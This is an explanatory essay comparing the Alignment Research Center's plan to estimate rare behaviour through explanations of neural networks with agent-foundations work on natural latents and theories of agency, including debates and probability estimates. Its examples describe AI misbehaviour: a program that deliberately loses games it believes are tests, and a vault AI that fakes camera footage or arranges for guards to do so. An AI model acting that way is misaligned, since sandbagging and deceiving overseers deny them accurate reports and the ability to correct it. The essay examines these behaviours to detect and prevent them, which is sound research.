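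Suppose two sealed letters carry the same date but unrelated messages. If Alice's latent is the date, any latent that Bob uses to explain what the letters share must contain the date. If her latent also includes the first letter's message, it still explains what the letters share, but Bob's might contain only the date, and he couldn't recover the message from it. A more useful example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You get almost the same temperature whichever region you measure, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions in one region from those in a distant one.

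The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and flip it 1,000 times and then another 1,000. The side that comes up more often in one batch usually comes up more often in the other, and there is real uncertainty mainly when the coin is nearly fair. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side is more common in the other, compared with one bit for the flip of a fair coin. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side is more common in a batch.

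But some concepts have no natural latent. Suppose two weather forecasters each say "rain" or "dry", agree 90% of the time, and sometimes disagree in either direction. Anything Alice could work out for certain from either forecast alone would have to be the same in every case, so it couldn't explain why the forecasters usually agree. If each forecaster makes a long series of forecasts, an approximate natural latent may exist, because either series is enough to estimate well what the two have in common.

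This is far from solving ELK, as the vault example shows. If the predictor knows about tampering and the owner doesn't, they will make different predictions about the cameras. The agreement condition then fails for those observations, and the two would have to find other observations on which they agree. And if a thief feeds the same fake picture to both cameras, the pictures have the fake in common, so a person and an AI could agree perfectly on a translation of that concept without learning anything about the diamond.

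Wentworth and Lorell call their conditions a first step, and say that people would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. Even so, they state precisely when concepts carry over, and their statement applies to any system that meets the conditions, whatever its architecture.

### Why the estimate may not need the word "trying"

On its website, the Alignment Research Center describes alignment as a problem about what AI systems are "trying" to do, and warns that powerful systems could cause harm by trying to deceive people. Christiano's plan is meant to prevent that harm without defining "trying".

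*Returning to ARC* gives a chess example in which the estimated chance of winning drops when a program isn't trying, even though the output contains nothing about trying. Suppose a program wins 90% of its ordinary games but deliberately loses most games that it takes to be tests. From equally good positions, the estimated chance of winning is 90% in an ordinary game and 20% in a supposed test. The developers can train the program until the two estimates match, without deciding whether it "wanted" to lose.

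A low number is ambiguous, though, because a weak program would also get 20%. The difference matters a lot to developers who ask an AI for help with safety research, since they would respond differently to an AI that can't do the work than to one that won't. Christiano expects a good explanation to help here too, because people could use it to find changes that make the bad play less likely. If removing a sign that the game is a test raised the estimate from 20% to 90%, the program must already have had the ability to play well. That comparison gives developers much of what they wanted from a definition of trying.

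An explanation of a neural network would not give people a readable description of its goal. Christiano says that an explanation might help answer a precise question about the rules of chess but definitely wouldn't let anyone explain the rules to another person. Someone who hopes to inspect and judge an AI's goal would still need something more like a theory of agency.

The method also needs a question with a definite answer, which is easy to find for chess and much harder for a takeover.

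### When the shortest explanation mentions a goal

Matolcsi thinks the explanations themselves will still involve goals. For example, he doesn't know who supplies the shop's food or how it arrives, but he expects to find food there tomorrow because the shop employs fairly competent people whose job is to stock it. He thinks nobody can explain events concisely in a world full of agents without this kind of reasoning, so a formal explanation of why a diamond appears on camera will also include steps in which somebody wants something and competently brings it about.

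If ARC accepts too many of these steps, the explanation stops being useful. For example, "The vault's AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains the picture whether the AI stopped the thief or faked the image. In his time at ARC, Matolcsi never learned which steps it would accept.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now has a better answer for what happens inside the network. An explanation as large as the network has room to set out the steps of the AI's planning instead of summarizing them as a wish. An ARC researcher uses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without copying human games, to illustrate how short and long descriptions might work together. A short program containing the rules, the training method and a random seed would in principle reproduce AlphaZero exactly, but running it means repeating the training. He suggests adding longer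 programs that run faster.

The short program almost states AlphaZero's goal, since it describes the network as whatever results from training to win. The longer ones would have to include more about how it wins, which people need to know to tell a real defense from a fake one. The researcher calls his thoughts on this part of the agenda half-baked, and ARC has no worked example of how to choose among such descriptions.

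The problem is worse for people and machines outside the network. ARC plans to take facts about the AI's surroundings as given, which is reasonable for Matolcsi's shop. But a vault AI that hires guards can choose ones who will produce the right picture by any means, and then the AI has arranged the fact that "the guards do their job". A theory of agency might help us work out what the guards want, but no existing result comes close to that.

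### Which differences matter to people

A commenter on Christiano's 2026 post doubts that a network's weights can show which differences matter to people, and points out that there are endless ways to summarize a computation. Developers who want to use an explanation have to decide which details they can ignore, so they need a rule for when swapping one internal state for another makes no difference to alignment. The rule has to specify who must find the result acceptable, over what period, and given which permissions and false beliefs.

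The commenter compares this to judging whether an employee did what a manager intended. To decide, you would need to know what the manager asked for and why, whether the manager was mistaken, how the action affected others, and whether the employee could have asked for clarification. A complete account of the employee's brain would leave out much of this information.

Christiano's plan doesn't require the weights to determine these matters. People put what they care about into the question, and the explanation is supposed to keep all the structure so that nobody has to choose the relevant parts beforehand. The plan therefore depends heavily on the question. The commenter anticipates this response and objects that alignment researchers keep putting the difficult part into an abstraction, such as a "reward function" or "catastrophe detector", and then reason rigorously about everything else.

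The objection also applies to a theory of agency. Developers who could read an AI's goal perfectly would still have to decide whether it was good. Soares hopes to postpone most of that decision by giving the first powerful AIs limited tasks.

The ARC researcher who wrote about AlphaZero would postpone it too. His proposal is much like the ELK report's: he favors an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. Developers would have to distinguish actions that the user will eventually judge to have improved the world from actions that merely influence that judgment. He considers this a technical problem that ARC's tools would need to handle, and says ARC won't be able to test solutions for years.

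Another commenter distinguishes checking that a system has a defined property from checking that the property is the one people meant. A mechanism that reliably detects "diamonds" might respond to real diamonds, to pictures of them, or to the habits of the people who labeled the training data. The commenter describes a small experiment in which a probe could detect whether one mathematical statement implied another, but did barely better than chance when the same statements were reworded.

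Christiano concedes that philosophical work remains before an explanation can refer to something hidden, such as the diamond. He would like to define the diamond's presence as the property that causes certain regularities in what people observe. This resembles a natural latent, which also accounts for what separate observations have in common. So he may not need a theory of "trying", but he still needs a theory of how to refer to things in the world, and part of agent foundations is an attempt to build one. Faked cameras are a difficulty for both approaches.

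### Whether stating the problem is the hard part

In July 2022, Wentworth and Christiano argued about how to work on a problem this unclear. Christiano had told Soares that researchers should find and try to solve the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely. He thought Soares was relying on a rough intuition about the hard part of alignment that had not yet been tested much against reality or formal reasoning.

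Wentworth summarized Christiano, uncharitably by his own admission, as assuming that the problem isn't hard to state faithfully. If that is the hard part, researchers who work only on what they can already state will fail automatically. He thought that people who examine many alignment proposals soon notice similar bottlenecks, and that they should try to formalize the pattern. He compared ignoring the pattern until it is formalized to claiming to have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large trial is finished. He also worried that Christiano's method would produce plans that overlook dangers nobody has thought of.

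Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant that people could discuss examples of a difficulty and show how it makes particular proposals fail, not that the difficulty had to be formal. He agreed that a pattern across many failures would be worth studying, and said that ARC works in much the same way. But he didn't think anyone had found the sharp left turn by looking for such a pattern. In his view, existing proposals failed for more ordinary reasons, such as deceptive AIs, mismatched concepts, or people who are too easy to exploit. He knew of no proposal that avoided all of those problems and then failed because of a sharp left turn.

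Christiano compared himself to a cryptographer trying to stop attackers from intercepting messages. In this analogy, a skeptic tells the cryptographer that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that he is neglecting unknown dangers. Christiano thinks people who are good at security spend most of their time on specific attacks.

Someone, apparently Wentworth, replied briefly that this was a good answer and accepted most of it. Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth still maintained that Christiano was throwing away a useful class of evidence. Another participant suggested that their methods are more similar than they sound, since examples help people formalize a problem and a formal statement makes it easier to find examples. This participant still wanted more examples, because people easily get lost in abstractions.

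ARC's later experience gives each of them some support. Work on anomaly detection had plenty of concrete stories about robbers, cameras and sensors, but it stalled because nobody could turn the hope into a well-defined conjecture. For that problem, Wentworth was right about where the difficulty lay. His work with Lorell also shows that a vague question about translating concepts can become a theorem. But ARC made faster progress after it chose a narrower target. According to a 2025 ARC post, most of that year's unusually fast progress came from concentrating on outperforming random sampling. The exchange also never produced the example Christiano had asked for, of an otherwise successful plan that a sharp left turn would defeat.

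### Which theory is easier to build

The two theories would have different subjects, so a result that counts as progress on one may do little for the other.

| | ARC's theory of explanation | A theory of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What a particular network computes, and why | Goals, beliefs and plans in any system |
| Test cases | Random networks, small trained networks, later chess programs | Bacteria, markets, idealized agents, later trained AIs |
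| Results so far | Beats sampling on wide random networks, but can't explain a trained network with 432 parameters | Conditions for translating concepts, and proofs of some of AIXI's failures |
| Signs of failure | No method that explains several different small trained networks | Capable systems without the predicted structure, or important concepts with no natural latent |
| What success would give | Estimates of rare behavior that training could reduce | A way to find goals that carries over to new designs |

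ARC's theory is easier to test. Researchers can run a network many times, average the results, and see whether their calculation estimates the average better than those runs do for the same amount of computation. The ARC researcher says ARC can also hand out parts of the problem, for instance by asking one academic to extend the methods to transformers and another to study a system from physics. Theories of agency have no comparable test. Researchers can check a proof about natural latents, but a correct proof doesn't show that the concepts people care about meet its conditions.

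ARC's approach is also vulnerable to counterexamples in mathematics. One that worries Matolcsi is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four, you can fill a square grid with that many rows with 1s and −1s so that any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Nearly all mathematicians expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason and couldn't find one. According to Matolcsi, ARC is now more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has an undiscovered simple explanation. He considers this an awkward foundation for an alignment program.

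A theory that is easy to test can still be hard to finish. ARC has to account for everything that a network with perhaps a trillion parameters has learned, and do it again for each new network. A theory of agency wouldn't need to explain every weight, and its theorems wouldn't have to be proved again for each network, but it would have to be right about minds that don't exist yet. Matolcsi compared ARC's work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another plans the road in New York. The comparison fits at least as well for agent foundations, which also has a very long way to go from Alice and Bob to the goals of a large language model.

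ARC and agent foundations researchers could both be formalizing the wrong thing. One critic of ARC compares its confidence in heuristic explanations to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving physics from simple rules on a grid. The mathematics may be interesting, but putting it at the root of a diagram doesn't show that everything else depends on it. The critic notes that some of the most useful mathematics in physics began with regularities observed in real systems, and wants ARC to work more closely with researchers who study real networks. An ARC researcher said this was probably the best critique of the agenda he had read. He said that ARC had become less attached to particular formalisms and had probably concentrated too much on the most specific ones in the past. The critic's advice would also suit agent foundations, where researchers have even fewer experiments to test their ideas against.

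An unfinished theory could still be useful. The same ARC researcher thinks that a framework people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be good for something, even if the larger plan changed. Matolcsi expects that ARC might at least discover a neat practical technique. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept is likely to survive in a later theory. On present evidence, a mathematics of explanation is easier to make progress on, but that doesn't mean ARC will complete it first.

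### The odds people have given

Christiano's estimate of about 10% is for reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. He lists three requirements:

- ARC can find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work for models trained on real-world data, by separating what people must learn about the environment from what they can calculate about the model.
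- The resulting estimates are as good as ARC is aiming for, including on questions that sampling can't answer but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

He expects success to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a lot. Overall, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might lower that risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This estimate also includes smaller ways the work might help.

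Matolcsi recalled in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. He gave that range without Christiano's deadline or requirements, so comparing the two figures can't show whether ARC has become less confident.

Matolcsi's own estimate, made before the 2026 changes to the plan, was about 0%. He was nervous that this would sound overconfident, but he thought the stakes were so high that if he gave a higher number just to seem modest, he would have to conclude that he should go back to work at ARC.

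Nobody in these exchanges gave comparable odds for a theory of agency. The closest estimate is from Soares, who guessed in 2022 that work like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's would take about a century at its pace at the time.
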